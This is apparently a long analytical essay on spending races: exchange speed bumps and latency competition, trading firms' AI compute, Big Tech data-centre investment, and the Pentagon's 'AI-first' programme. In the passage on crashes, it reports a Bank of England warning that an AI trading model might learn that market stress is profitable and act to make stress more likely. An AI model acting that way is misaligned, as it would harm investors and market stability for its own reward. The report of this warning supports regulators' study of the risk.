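A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to some or all orders. It is a much smaller change than a batch auction, because trading stays continuous and the exchange can keep most of its existing system.

A symmetric speed bump delays every message equally, say by 350 microseconds, so the firm that would have won the race still wins. An asymmetric bump delays only orders that would trade against an existing quote. If the delay is 3 milliseconds, the market maker can cancel its stale quote at once while the snipers wait. But if the market maker is still too slow, the snipers are again racing one another.

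Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, tested both kinds on 56 management students at the University of Toronto. They played 32 rounds in groups of three. In each round, a stale quote worth 100 coins appeared. The first student to reach it won all 100, unless a computer acting as the market maker cancelled it first. Before trading began, each student received 10 or 20 coins to keep or spend on speed. Someone who bought no speed took five seconds on average, the same as the computer. Spending everything on the most effective technology in the experiment cut this to half a second.

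With those numbers and 10 coins to spend, the expected results without a speed bump, counting any coins kept, are:

| | Each student who buys full speed | Each student who buys none |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody buys** | – | 35 |
| **One buys** | 77 | 18 |
| **Two buy** | 45 | 15 |
| **All three buy** | 32 | – |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with three players. The actual students could also spend only some of their coins, and without a speed bump they spent 75 percent on average.

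An asymmetric speed bump cut spending on speed by about 20 percent, while a symmetric one had almost no effect. Lengthening the asymmetric bump by two seconds cut spending by roughly another 8 percent. The researchers had expected random delays to encourage more spending than fixed ones, since a rival's order might happen to be held up for longer, but they found no clear difference.

We can't use a game with students, small stakes and delays of whole seconds to predict what a trading firm will spend on microwave towers. But a race survives an asymmetric speed bump for the same reason in the game and in real markets. The bump helps the market maker against the snipers and leaves each sniper with the same motive to beat the others. This evidence suggests that an exchange that wants to end spending on speed needs a stronger measure than an asymmetric bump.

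### What happened when exchanges slowed down

In June 2019 the German exchange Eurex introduced Europe's first asymmetric bump, for options on French and German shares. *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) studied the French options, where the delay was 3 milliseconds. Trading in them was split almost evenly between Eurex and its rival Euronext, which had no bump.

Quoted spreads on Eurex fell by 15.9 percent, and high-frequency trading there declined. The effective spread, which reflects actual trade prices, fell by only 0.6 percent. Trading volume fell by 5.1 percent, although the French market regulator found no significant effect on volume when it studied the same change.

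Euronext's market improved as well. For options available on both exchanges, spreads fell by 8.5 percent on Eurex and 7.2 percent on Euronext. Le Moign suggests that traders who moved from Eurex to Euronext may have increased competition there. That's possible, but Euronext had no speed bump and improved almost as much, so some other cause may have helped both exchanges. For options that traded only on Eurex, the analysis found less high-frequency trading and no other effect. The bump appears to have done what Eurex wanted, and by February 2022 the exchange had extended it to all its equity and index options. The evidence that it benefited the market as a whole is weaker. The study also did not measure spending on speed, and its rough indicator of high-frequency trading rose on Euronext as it fell on Eurex, so at least part of the race may simply have moved to Euronext.

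The evidence from North America is hard to interpret. IEX, a US exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds but doesn't delay its own repricing of "pegged" orders, whose prices automatically follow the wider market, so it can update these orders before a sniper reaches them. Many researchers, including Le Moign, treat the delay as a symmetric bump that improved trading, but Aramian and Comerton-Forde point out that it isn't symmetric in practice. IEX's success is therefore evidence for protecting quotes rather than for symmetric bumps. In Canada, the TSX Alpha exchange introduced a bump in 2015 and changed its fees at the same time. Two studies disagree about whether trading conditions got worse, and neither can cleanly separate the effect of the bump from that of the fees.

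Aquis, a European exchange, went much further in 2016 and banned firms trading for themselves from taking other people's quotes. Aramian and Comerton-Forde describe the ban as effectively an infinite delay. They cite research by Qu, which found that spreads on Aquis were 11 percent narrower after the ban, with no harm to other exchanges.

Few exchanges have done anything like this. Aramian and Comerton-Forde think many fear losing the fast firms, which produce much of an exchange's trading volume and therefore its revenue. Exchanges also charge trading firms for their fastest data feeds and for space beside the exchange's computers, and a rule that removed the advantage of being microseconds faster would make these products worth much less. An exchange that slows down alone bears those losses while its rivals gain the business. Khapko and Zoican add that when exchanges do adopt speed bumps,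 they design them to win customers rather than to end the race.

### From faster trades to bigger models

Trading firms also compete on AI. Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI* traces a shift from clever algorithms to speed, then to unusual data such as satellite pictures of car parks, and now to large AI models. Ron Minsky, who co-leads technology at the trading firm Jane Street, says some of its strategies have to respond in under 100 nanoseconds. Blockworks estimates that an advanced language model might be a million times slower, which is about a tenth of a second. Such a model is too slow for sniping, which means trading on outdated quotes before they are updated, but it may still be able to predict a price a minute ahead.

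In a latency race, every firm knows the right price, and the fastest one gets the money. When firms use AI to predict prices, two with different predictions can both make a profit, so a second-best model is still worth having. But when their models reach the same conclusion, they want the same trade, and the faster firm gets the better price. Firms therefore still compete on speed as well as prediction. Marc Khoury of Hudson River Trading describes his job partly as finding the best trade-offs between a model's accuracy and its speed.

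In April 2026 Jane Street committed about $6 billion to rent AI computing from the cloud company CoreWeave and bought $1 billion of its shares (CoreWeave, 2026). Jane Street said the deal would let its researchers "move at the pace our competitive business demands". A second contract, with Crusoe, is worth about $13 billion over five years, according to NDTV Profit's *Crusoe Signs Roughly $13 Billion AI Cloud Deal With Jane Street*, which cites unnamed sources. The Next Web's *Jane Street signs $13bn five-year AI cloud deal with Crusoe* reports that neither company has confirmed the amount.

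Jane Street can easily afford the Crusoe contract, which would cost about $2.6 billion a year. The firm took in a record $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). It is also building data centres for itself. Jane Street's *A look inside our newest data center* describes one in Texas with 4,032 GPUs, the chips that firms use to train and run AI models, and Blockworks reports plans for another site.

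Other firms are buying too. In October 2026, McMurray, in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, compared what they disclose:

| Firm | Disclosed computing |
|---|---|
| **XTX Markets** | Over 25,000 GPUs, up from 20,000 in 2024 |
| **Jane Street** | "Tens of thousands" of GPUs, plus the two cloud contracts |
| **Hudson River Trading** | Clusters "larger than most national labs", plus four cloud suppliers |
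| **Jump Trading** | Thousands of GPUs and similar chips |
| **Susquehanna** | Thousands of GPUs |
| **Quadrature** | 2,000 GPUs |
| **Citadel Securities** | No total given; rents from Google |

Most of these figures come from the firms' own websites and job advertisements, where they are meant partly to impress recruits. The phrase "larger than most national labs" gives no figure that anyone could check. The firms do compete for recruits, however. The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs* reports first-year pay of $450,000 to $650,000 for people with doctorates in machine learning and related fields, whom AI companies also want to hire.

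Trading firms can see much less of each other's progress in AI than in the older race to cut latency. A firm that loses a latency race learns so almost immediately, because the exchange notifies it that its order failed. Jane Street gets no such notice when XTX trains a better model, because trading firms keep their models secret. Competitors can see mostly chips, contracts and hiring, so a cautious firm may match its rivals' spending without knowing whether that spending has achieved anything.

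It is also uncertain whether society gains from the new race. Unlike faster sniping, a good model could find information that prices don't yet reflect, which would be of some use to investors. But if the model only predicts what everybody will know a minute later, the benefit is small compared with the several billion dollars spent on computing.

### What the big banks are spending

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, plans to spend $19.8 billion on technology in 2026, up 10 percent, according to EMARKETER's *Dimon frames AI as a core strategic priority for JPMorgan*. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, defends the spending by pointing to competitors. He told analysts in January that he would not hold to an expense target only for them to ask in ten years, "How did JPMorgan get left behind?" (Estrada, 2026, *JPMorgan CEO and CFO*). He named the financial-technology companies Revolut and SoFi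 and the broker Charles Schwab as competitors. His later letter to shareholders included Citadel among JPMorgan's challengers.

Bank of America spent around $13 billion on technology in 2025 and planned to spend 10 percent more on technology development in 2026, according to Business Insider's *Bank of America Is Upping Its Tech Budget*.

These technology budgets also pay for ordinary software and computer systems, so JPMorgan's AI spending is an unknown part of its $19.8 billion. Leffert, in *JPMorgan invests for new age of competition amid AI fears*, reports that Dimon has said the bank's AI investment and its payoff are hard to measure. Dimon did say that about 150,000 employees use the bank's internal language model each week, and that they say it saves them four hours a day. That is half of a normal working day, which is hard to believe as an average for so many people.

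Rivalry probably explains part of the spending. Leffert quotes Dimon as saying that technology competitors have "badly beat" the bank in the past. But an executive whose costs are rising has an obvious reason to talk about competitors, since the need to keep up is easier to defend than a return he can't measure. A bank that is slow to adopt AI might lose customers over several years, while a trading firm that is slow to reach a stale quote loses the whole profit from that trade at once. JPMorgan therefore has more room than a high-frequency trader to wait and see what works. If it spends too much, its shareholders pay most of the cost.

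Banks also lend to the companies building data centres, and hasty lending by one bank could affect others. Sharon Yeshaya, Morgan Stanley's chief financial officer, said in October 2026 that the worry was other firms loosening their credit standards, according to CNA's *As Wall Street banks finance and adopt AI, risks mount*.

### Crashes, shared models and regulators' powers

Fast automated trading also creates a risk that the spread doesn't reflect. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. US market regulators traced the crash to a large automated sale of stock-index futures on a day when investors were already nervous. The selling program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised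 the volume, so the program sold faster. Futures prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

The programs in this episode did damage because each reacted to the others faster than a person could step in. This did not require advanced AI, and the programs were not copies of one another. Similar AI models could make the problem worse. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading models might lead firms to take similar positions and behave alike in a crisis, which would amplify it. It also said a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make stress more likely.

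These are warnings about what could happen, and there is little evidence on how similar the models are. According to Blockworks, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading build their own models because general ones from AI companies aren't good enough at predicting prices. That lowers the risk of a single faulty model misleading everyone, but herding is still possible because firms that train on the same market history with similar methods may decide to sell at the same moment.

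Regulators already have considerable power over how firms trade. US exchanges must halt trading across the market if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day. US brokers must run automatic checks on orders before sending them to an exchange. European Union law requires firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems and to be able to cancel all their orders at once. The UK regulator can demand records, which let Aquilina and colleagues count the races. In the United States, an exchange that wants a speed bump needs approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, so regulators can also block attempts to slow trading.

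All of these powers apply to orders, trading systems and exchanges, and none limits how much computing a trading firm may buy or how large a model it may train.

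## Cloud companies and the data-centre spending race

Trading firms are small buyers of AI computing. Jane Street's $13 billion contract with Crusoe equals roughly three weeks of Amazon's capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta spend the most on AI data centres. The first three are cloud companies, which rent computing to other businesses, while Meta builds mostly for its own products.

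### Yearly spending and long-term commitments

The four companies' capital spending came to about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. In February, *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (Day and Bang, 2026) put the companies' plans for 2026 at about $650 billion. Another 21 large US companies, including Exxon Mobil, Walmart and the biggest carmakers, railways and defence contractors, expected to spend $180 billion between them, less than Amazon alone now plans to spend. By the end of October, the four companies' total for 2026 had risen to about $740 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which draws on the Financial Times.

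| | Planned for 2026 | Spent, July to September | Free cash flow, July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | $220bn | $75.8bn | −$33.5bn |
| **Alphabet** | $195–205bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn |
| **Microsoft** | about $175bn | $45.2bn | +$18.6bn |
| **Meta** | $135–145bn | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn |

The figure for Microsoft's year comes from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's total includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026).

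Alphabet's ordinary business brought in $42.3 billion in cash from July to September, and its capital spending was $51.4 billion. Its free cash flow, which is the first figure minus the second, was therefore negative $9.1 billion. It still reported a profit of $26.2 billion, because companies spread the cost of a chip or a building in their accounts over the years it should last. Until this year, neither Alphabet nor Meta had ever had a quarter of negative free cash flow as a public company.

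The four companies and Oracle, another cloud company, have also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*. About $1.3 trillion of this is rent on future leases and $1.9 trillion is for other purchases. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts Alphabet's share at $1.08 trillion, some of it due after 2031. Meta's share is over $800 billion, nearly half of it rent on data centres, payable over up to 30 years.

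Adding the $3 trillion to the $740 billion would count some spending twice. A chip that Alphabet has ordered counts as a commitment today and as capital spending when it arrives. The companies also report their commitments in different ways, and some of the committed money is for consumer gadgets and content licences.

The same gap between yearly and long-term figures is much wider at Anthropic, which has no older business to pay for its AI. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares. Anthropic's future spending commitments, mostly for computing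 and infrastructure, come to about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Much of this money would go to cloud companies, whose own commitments cover the same data centres, so these totals overlap as well.

### Why executives would rather build too much

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an earnings call in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, partly because Alphabet could find other uses for the equipment. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly.

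An executive can hold this view without knowing how much demand there will be. In April 2026 Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta lacked "a very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). The view depends on whether building too little would cost more than building too much, and there are several reasons to think it would.

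A data centre and its power connection can take years to build, so a company has to decide now how much capacity it will have in 2028. A company that orders too much can cut later orders and wait for demand to catch up, but one that orders too little may be short of capacity for a year or two, however much it is willing to pay. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said in April that the company had underestimated how much computing it needed, according to Financial Express' *Big Tech Earnings Report* (2026).

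Chips are scarce too, so a company that orders late waits longer or pays more. Anthropic's short-term contracts are one example. Even Alphabet, which designs its own AI chips, rents capacity from other cloud companies, and its finance chief expects this to reduce profit margins, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. A cloud company that runs out of capacity has to turn customers away. Those customers may then sign a multiyear contract with a rival and build their software around its services, so a brief shortage can cost the company years of revenue.

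CNA reports that investors worry both that these companies will overspend and that they will fall behind by spending too little. When Meta created a new class of shares in October, partly to raise money, it told shareholders that "the scale of investment required to compete" was significant and that it faced fierce competition at home and abroad (Meta, 2026). This is good evidence that rivalry affects how much Meta spends, though the new shares also help Zuckerberg keep control of the company.

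The companies publish their results and plans every quarter, so they can see each other's spending far better than trading firms can see each other's AI models. This visibility would make restraint easier in a trust dilemma. So far, it has mostly let analysts ask each company whether it is spending enough to keep up. Gil Luria, an analyst at the broker DA Davidson, told Day and Bang that the four companies saw AI computing as a winner-takes-all or winner-takes-most market, and that "none of them is willing to lose".

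### A spending contest for a fixed prize

A simple model shows what happens if Luria's description is right. Suppose *n* equal companies compete for one prize worth *V*. Each decides how much to spend, none gets its money back, and a company's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. If one company spends *x* and all of them together spend *X*, its expected profit is:

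*V* × *x*/*X* − *x*

An extra dollar raises the company's chance of winning by (*X* − *x*)/*X*². It keeps spending until that extra chance is worth exactly a dollar, which means *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² = 1. The companies are equal, so *X* = *nx*. Solving for *x* shows that each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend:

*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*

With a prize of $1,000 billion, the results are:

| Companies | Each spends | Total spending | Expected profit for each |
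|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | $250bn | $500bn | $250bn |
| **4** | $187.5bn | $750bn | $62.5bn |
| **5** | $160bn | $800bn | $40bn |
| **10** | $90bn | $900bn | $10bn |

Two companies together spend half the value of the prize, and four spend three quarters of it. If all four halved their spending, each would still have a one-in-four chance of winning and would save about $94 billion. But if only three halved their spending, the fourth would do best by spending more than before. As more companies join, total spending approaches the full value of the prize, as it did among high-frequency traders. Companies are still joining the data-centre race. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres, according to Finance.ua.

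Cloud computing differs from this contest because several companies can win. Amazon and Google can both sell all their capacity, and Amazon's success does not make Google's data centres worthless. New capacity also attracts customers who would otherwise not have bought AI from anyone, so the market grows as companies spend.

Suppose every dollar that any of the four companies spends adds 50 cents to the prize, and they share the larger prize in proportion to their spending. Each company then gets back 50 cents of every dollar it spends, which halves the real cost of competing. The four now spend twice as much, $1,500 billion, competing for a prize that has grown to $1,750 billion, and each still expects a profit of $62.5 billion. If every dollar added more than a dollar to the prize, a company would want to build as much as it could even without rivals.

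High spending therefore does not prove that the companies are wasting money. We would also need to know how much of their revenue comes from new business and how much they are taking from each other.

Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race*, gets a more extreme result. He suggests that revenue may rise exponentially with an AI model's skill, as wages do with human skill in his calculations. Each improvement would then be worth more than the one before, and in many versions of his economic model a company invests until it can borrow no more. Kuhle points out that Google's planned spending for 2026 exceeded its cash flow for 2025. But its parent company, Alphabet, was not close to running out of money. It still had $265 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit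 Miss* (2026). The comparison with wages is also only an analogy, and Kuhle has no data on how revenue depends on an AI model's skill.

### Overinvestment or a response to demand?

Cloud revenue is the best evidence that the companies are responding to demand. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported that its cloud revenue had grown 39 percent in a year, to $46 billion, and the division's operating profit had risen from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Google's cloud revenue doubled to about $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), and its operating profit more than tripled.

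Meta has a weaker case, because it can't point to fast-growing cloud sales. It says AI already brings in substantial extra advertising revenue through better recommendations, and its total revenue grew 26 percent. But it says its newer AI investments will take longer to pay off than those in its core business.

Some of the demand for cloud computing comes from AI companies that the cloud companies partly own. Anthropic buys computing from Amazon, and Amazon (2026) recorded $53.4 billion of other income in the second quarter, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped growing, Amazon could lose both a customer and much of the value of its investment. TweakTown reports a warning that the boom depends on OpenAI and Anthropic continuing to raise money. Amazon may be less exposed than this suggests. The broker Hargreaves Lansdown finds in *Amazon (Q3 Results)* that Amazon's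 orders come from a wide mix of customers rather than a handful of AI companies.

Existing data-centre capacity is in heavy use. Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, says customers are taking new capacity almost as fast as the company installs it. But Amazon planned that capacity some time ago. Full data centres in 2026 are much weaker evidence of demand for those opening in 2029, especially when every company is responding to the same shortage by building more.

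Demand for AI would have to grow enormously to pay for all the new data centres. The consultancy Bain estimated that the build-out would need $2 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined the annual reports for 2025 of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It found that only 11 percent had built AI deeply into their business and another 10 percent used it in production. Adoption has plenty of room to grow, but much of the revenue the cloud companies are counting on has to come from customers who have barely started using AI.

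Current profits also leave out most of the cost of the newest equipment. A company that buys $120 billion of chips and expects them to last six years subtracts $20 billion a year from its profits. If better chips make them obsolete after four years, the real cost is $30 billion a year. When purchases grow this quickly, most of the cost falls on later years, so record profits in 2026 are only weak evidence that the spending will pay off.

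The telecoms boom of the 1990s shows that investors can be right about a technology and still lose money. US telecoms companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion in 2002, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). Several companies failed, but demand for communication kept growing and their cables became part of the later internet. Marciniak warns that AI chips lose value much faster than cables. A data-centre building may still be useful after a crash, but its chips could be nearly worthless by the time demand recovers.

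Marciniak also points out that profitable companies are paying for much of today's boom, whereas many telecoms companies relied heavily on debt, but this difference is shrinking. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet also raised $12.4 billion by selling shares in the third quarter, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026).

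On this evidence, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had good reasons to build the data centres they are running now. The argument that companies are overinvesting is stronger for Meta and for commitments that run into the 2030s. If demand fell short, shareholders would bear most of the loss, followed by lenders and any electricity customers left paying for unneeded power lines.

### Apple's decision to spend less

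Apple shows that a very large technology company can stay mostly out of the race. It spent about $13 billion on long-lived assets in its 2025 financial year, a tenth of what Amazon spent in 2025. Yu and colleagues gave Apple a lower score for AI adoption than the other six of the "Magnificent Seven" US technology companies, which have all had the top score since 2023.

Apple can avoid heavy spending on data centres because it sells phones and computers, and can buy AI from a company that has paid to develop it. In January 2026 it agreed to base its own AI models on Google's Gemini. Amazon would find this much harder because its cloud division sells computing. Meta could also rent AI for its apps, so its heavy spending looks more like a choice.

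The data-centre race has raised costs for Apple, even though Apple has stayed out of it. InfoCom's *Η επενδυτική κούρσα στην AI ξεπερνά το ένα τρισ. δολάρια* (2026) reports that memory makers have switched production from ordinary memory to the kind that AI chips need, which has reduced the supply for phones, computers and cars. TweakTown reports that Apple faces rising component costs and that its shares fell 6.3 percent in a week as investors expected lower sales and thinner margins. Apple's customers may pay part of the added cost.

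### What slows construction

Electricity is a serious constraint where many data centres share one part of the grid. Data centres used 5 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 22 percent in 2024. The Irish regulator now requires new data centres to provide enough generation or storage to match their maximum demand, and to add renewable supply. In Virginia, which has a very large cluster of data centres, a study for the state legislature found that it would be difficult to build enough power plants and lines to meet even half the growth in demand it forecast.

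A shortage of power can slow other people's projects rather than the data centres. In West London, data centres took up much of the spare grid capacity, which the network allocated to whoever asked first. From 2022, some housing developers heard that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection, Marciniak reports. The Virginia study estimated that new power plants and lines could add $14 to $37 to a typical household's monthly costs, although it found that data centres were paying their full share under existing rates. Oregon has responded to such worries by raising charges for large electricity users. This protects households, but the charges may not deter a company that plans to spend $200 billion in a year.

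**Local opposition** has changed or moved projects more often than it has ended them. In February 2024 a court in Chile partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre because the environmental assessment had not considered how climate change would affect the local groundwater. Google withdrew the design and said it would propose one with air cooling, which uses less water. Several counties in the US state of Georgia adopted temporary bans on new data centres in 2025, but a developer can look for land in the next county. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 until 2022, and many developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia.

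Falling share prices have so far had little visible effect on spending. Alphabet's shares fell 13 percent after its October results, erasing about half a trillion dollars of market value, but the company kept its spending plan for 2026 and said it would spend significantly more in 2027. Investors also do not consistently punish spending. In January, Microsoft had the second-largest one-day loss of market value of any company in history after its spending exceeded estimates. In July it had the largest gain ever, $450 billion, after it reported its fastest cloud growth in four years, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. A chief executive could reasonably conclude that investors will forgive heavy spending if revenue grows fast enough.

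Lenders have more power over companies with less cash. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative before Alphabet's or Meta's, and the company doesn't expect it to recover until 2028. It plans to have suppliers finance some equipment and customers pay in advance, according to IT之家. These arrangements let Oracle keep building by moving some of the risk to other companies. If lenders became more cautious, the financially weaker companies would probably have to stop first, while the richest could continue.

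Despite these constraints, analysts expect capital spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

Limits on chip supply are harder to avoid, because moving a data centre to another country does not create more chips. While chip factories are running at full capacity, a company that spends more mostly gets chips that a rival would have bought, or pushes up the price. In April, Meta attributed part of the increase in its planned spending to rising component costs, Business Standard reports. The increase in spending from $410 billion to $740 billion therefore overstates the growth in computing power.

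Even a real shortage of computing might not slow AI research much. Companies choose how to divide their chips between research and customers, and Meta told investors that its present and planned capacity gives it "flexibility" to move computing between training models and its other business. A company short of chips could protect its research and make its customers wait, which would slow the adoption of AI more than its development. Researchers also keep finding ways to get more capability from the same chips. A shortage would hold back the most capable models only if it affected all the leading developers and lasted longer than they could offset by taking chips from their customers.

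## Armed forces and the Pentagon's "AI-first" programme

The US armed forces buy frontier AI from some of the same companies that are building these data centres. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed the "speed wins" strategy on 9 January 2026. It relies on the "hundreds of billions" that private firms are investing, so the Pentagon doesn't need to build the best AI model itself, only to adopt other companies' models quickly.

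### What the memorandum orders

Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force that redesigns its work around AI instead of adding AI to existing routines. The Department of War has seven "pace-setting projects" for this, each under a single leader who reports progress every month. Swarm Forge brings elite combat units together with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents to help commanders with tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". GenAI.mil gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models. The other three projects cover simulation, deterrence and office work.

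| Deadline | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| **30 days** | Commanders name an officer to lead on AI, and each major part of the department picks at least three more projects to speed up |
| **60 days** | Plans for hiring AI specialists |
| **90 days** | Tests of whether AI models are "objective" |
| **180 days** | Standard terms in AI contracts that allow "any lawful use" |
| **Six months** | First demonstrations of the seven projects |

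He also set up a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The "blockers" he wants to eliminate include testing and evaluation as well as contracting and hiring rules. The department's AI office ranks projects by speed and impact, and their future funding depends mainly on how much people use them and how much they help missions. The published text includes no measure of errors or of harm to civilians, although it has a classified annex.

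Hegseth states that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and bases his orders on that, but he never argues for it. He names no rival, not even China, and gives no evidence of what any rival is doing, though he says the United States is ahead. In the payoff tables, this amounts to assuming that the other side races. Racing is then the best reply in both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma, so we can't tell from the memorandum which of the two the armed forces face. Nor is it evidence that rivals would refuse to slow down, though perhaps we shouldn't expect such evidence from an order written to speed up a bureaucracy.

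### What the Pentagon asked for and what Congress did

For the 2027 financial year, which began in October 2026, the administration asked Congress to greatly increase funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones and other uncrewed systems in large numbers. Senator Joni Ernst said at a hearing in May that the group's budget would rise from $225 million to $55 billion, according to The Cipher Brief. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the administration also requested $29.5 billion for secure data centres, AI supercomputers and chips. Amazon's capital spending reaches that amount in about seven weeks.

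The group would spend only part of the $55 billion on AI. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down a $53.6 billion request, which is probably the same money, and lists it under a drone-buying programme called Drone Dominance. Of this, $16.9 billion would buy uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion would buy defences against drones, and $13.5 billion would help supply troops under attack. Only $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy", which covers machines that work together.

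Most of the money depends on a separate $350 billion package that the administration wants Congress to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The House Appropriations Committee called this approach "risky and uncoordinated" and approved $1 billion for the autonomous warfare group, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. Since $1 billion and $53.6 billion add up to roughly the figure Ernst gave, the committee may have funded the part of the request in the ordinary budget. The House's defence policy bill also left out the $350 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*.

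The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports more money for drones, but adds that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve lasting progress. In October Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion as a one-time investment. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that if Congress refuses, the department might give up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones.

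The committee has voted, but both chambers still have to pass the same bill and the president has to sign it before any money is appropriated. The jump from $225 million to $55 billion therefore shows how much the Pentagon wants to spend. Even the committee's $1 billion would be more than four times the group's 2026 budget.

### Why commanders want speed

The "kill chain" is the military term for the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Someone detects a possible target. Others work out what it is, check whether the law allows an attack and whether civilians are nearby, and choose a weapon. A commander then approves the strike.

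Suppose an enemy missile launcher moves every 40 minutes and is spotted as soon as it stops. If the military takes an hour to identify and strike it, the strike hits empty ground. If it takes 30 minutes, the strike destroys the launcher. Cutting the time to 10 minutes gains nothing until the enemy responds by moving every 20. Each side's improvement changes how fast the other has to be, though a commander doesn't lose everything by being a microsecond late, as a trading firm can.

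AI also lets the same staff handle more targets. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines data from more than 150 sources for commanders. Adding language models to it let the US military process five times as many targets a day, according to GZERO Media's *The Anthropic-Pentagon fallout, explained* (2026).

Unlike a remotely piloted drone, one that can finish an attack by itself needs neither a pilot nor a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Hegseth wants to move from thousands of autonomous systems to hundreds of thousands and eventually millions, far more than the armed forces could supply with pilots.

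Missile defence leaves the least time for a human decision. Michael told Ernst's subcommittee that a space-based interceptor might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before it releases decoys. Armed forces have used automatic defences against missiles and aircraft for decades, and the target is usually a machine in the air rather than a building that might have people inside. Mistakes still happen, as in 2003, when US Patriot batteries operating largely automatically shot down a British and an American aircraft.

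In cyber operations, an attacking program can spread through a network while the defenders are still discussing the first alert. A model that finds weaknesses for its owner to fix can find the same weaknesses in an opponent's systems, so even a purely defensive programme gives the other side reason to worry.

The case for automation is therefore much stronger for shooting down a missile than for choosing a building to bomb. If both sides automate, their systems might also escalate a clash before anyone could intervene, much as trading programs amplified one another's selling in the 2010 flash crash.

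### China's programme, seen from outside

China's 2019 defence white paper states that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Chinese strategists write of "intelligentised" war, in which AI supports everything from logistics to command. The Chinese government publishes no budget for military AI and nothing as detailed as Hegseth's memorandum, so outsiders rely mostly on purchasing notices and military journals for evidence.

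Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, examined 343 contracts for AI-related equipment that Chinese military units and state arms companies published in 2020. The purchases, much like those in the United States, included autonomous vehicles, reconnaissance, maintenance, simulation, command systems and target recognition. Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but this estimate is now old and could not include secret contracts. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, found nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024.

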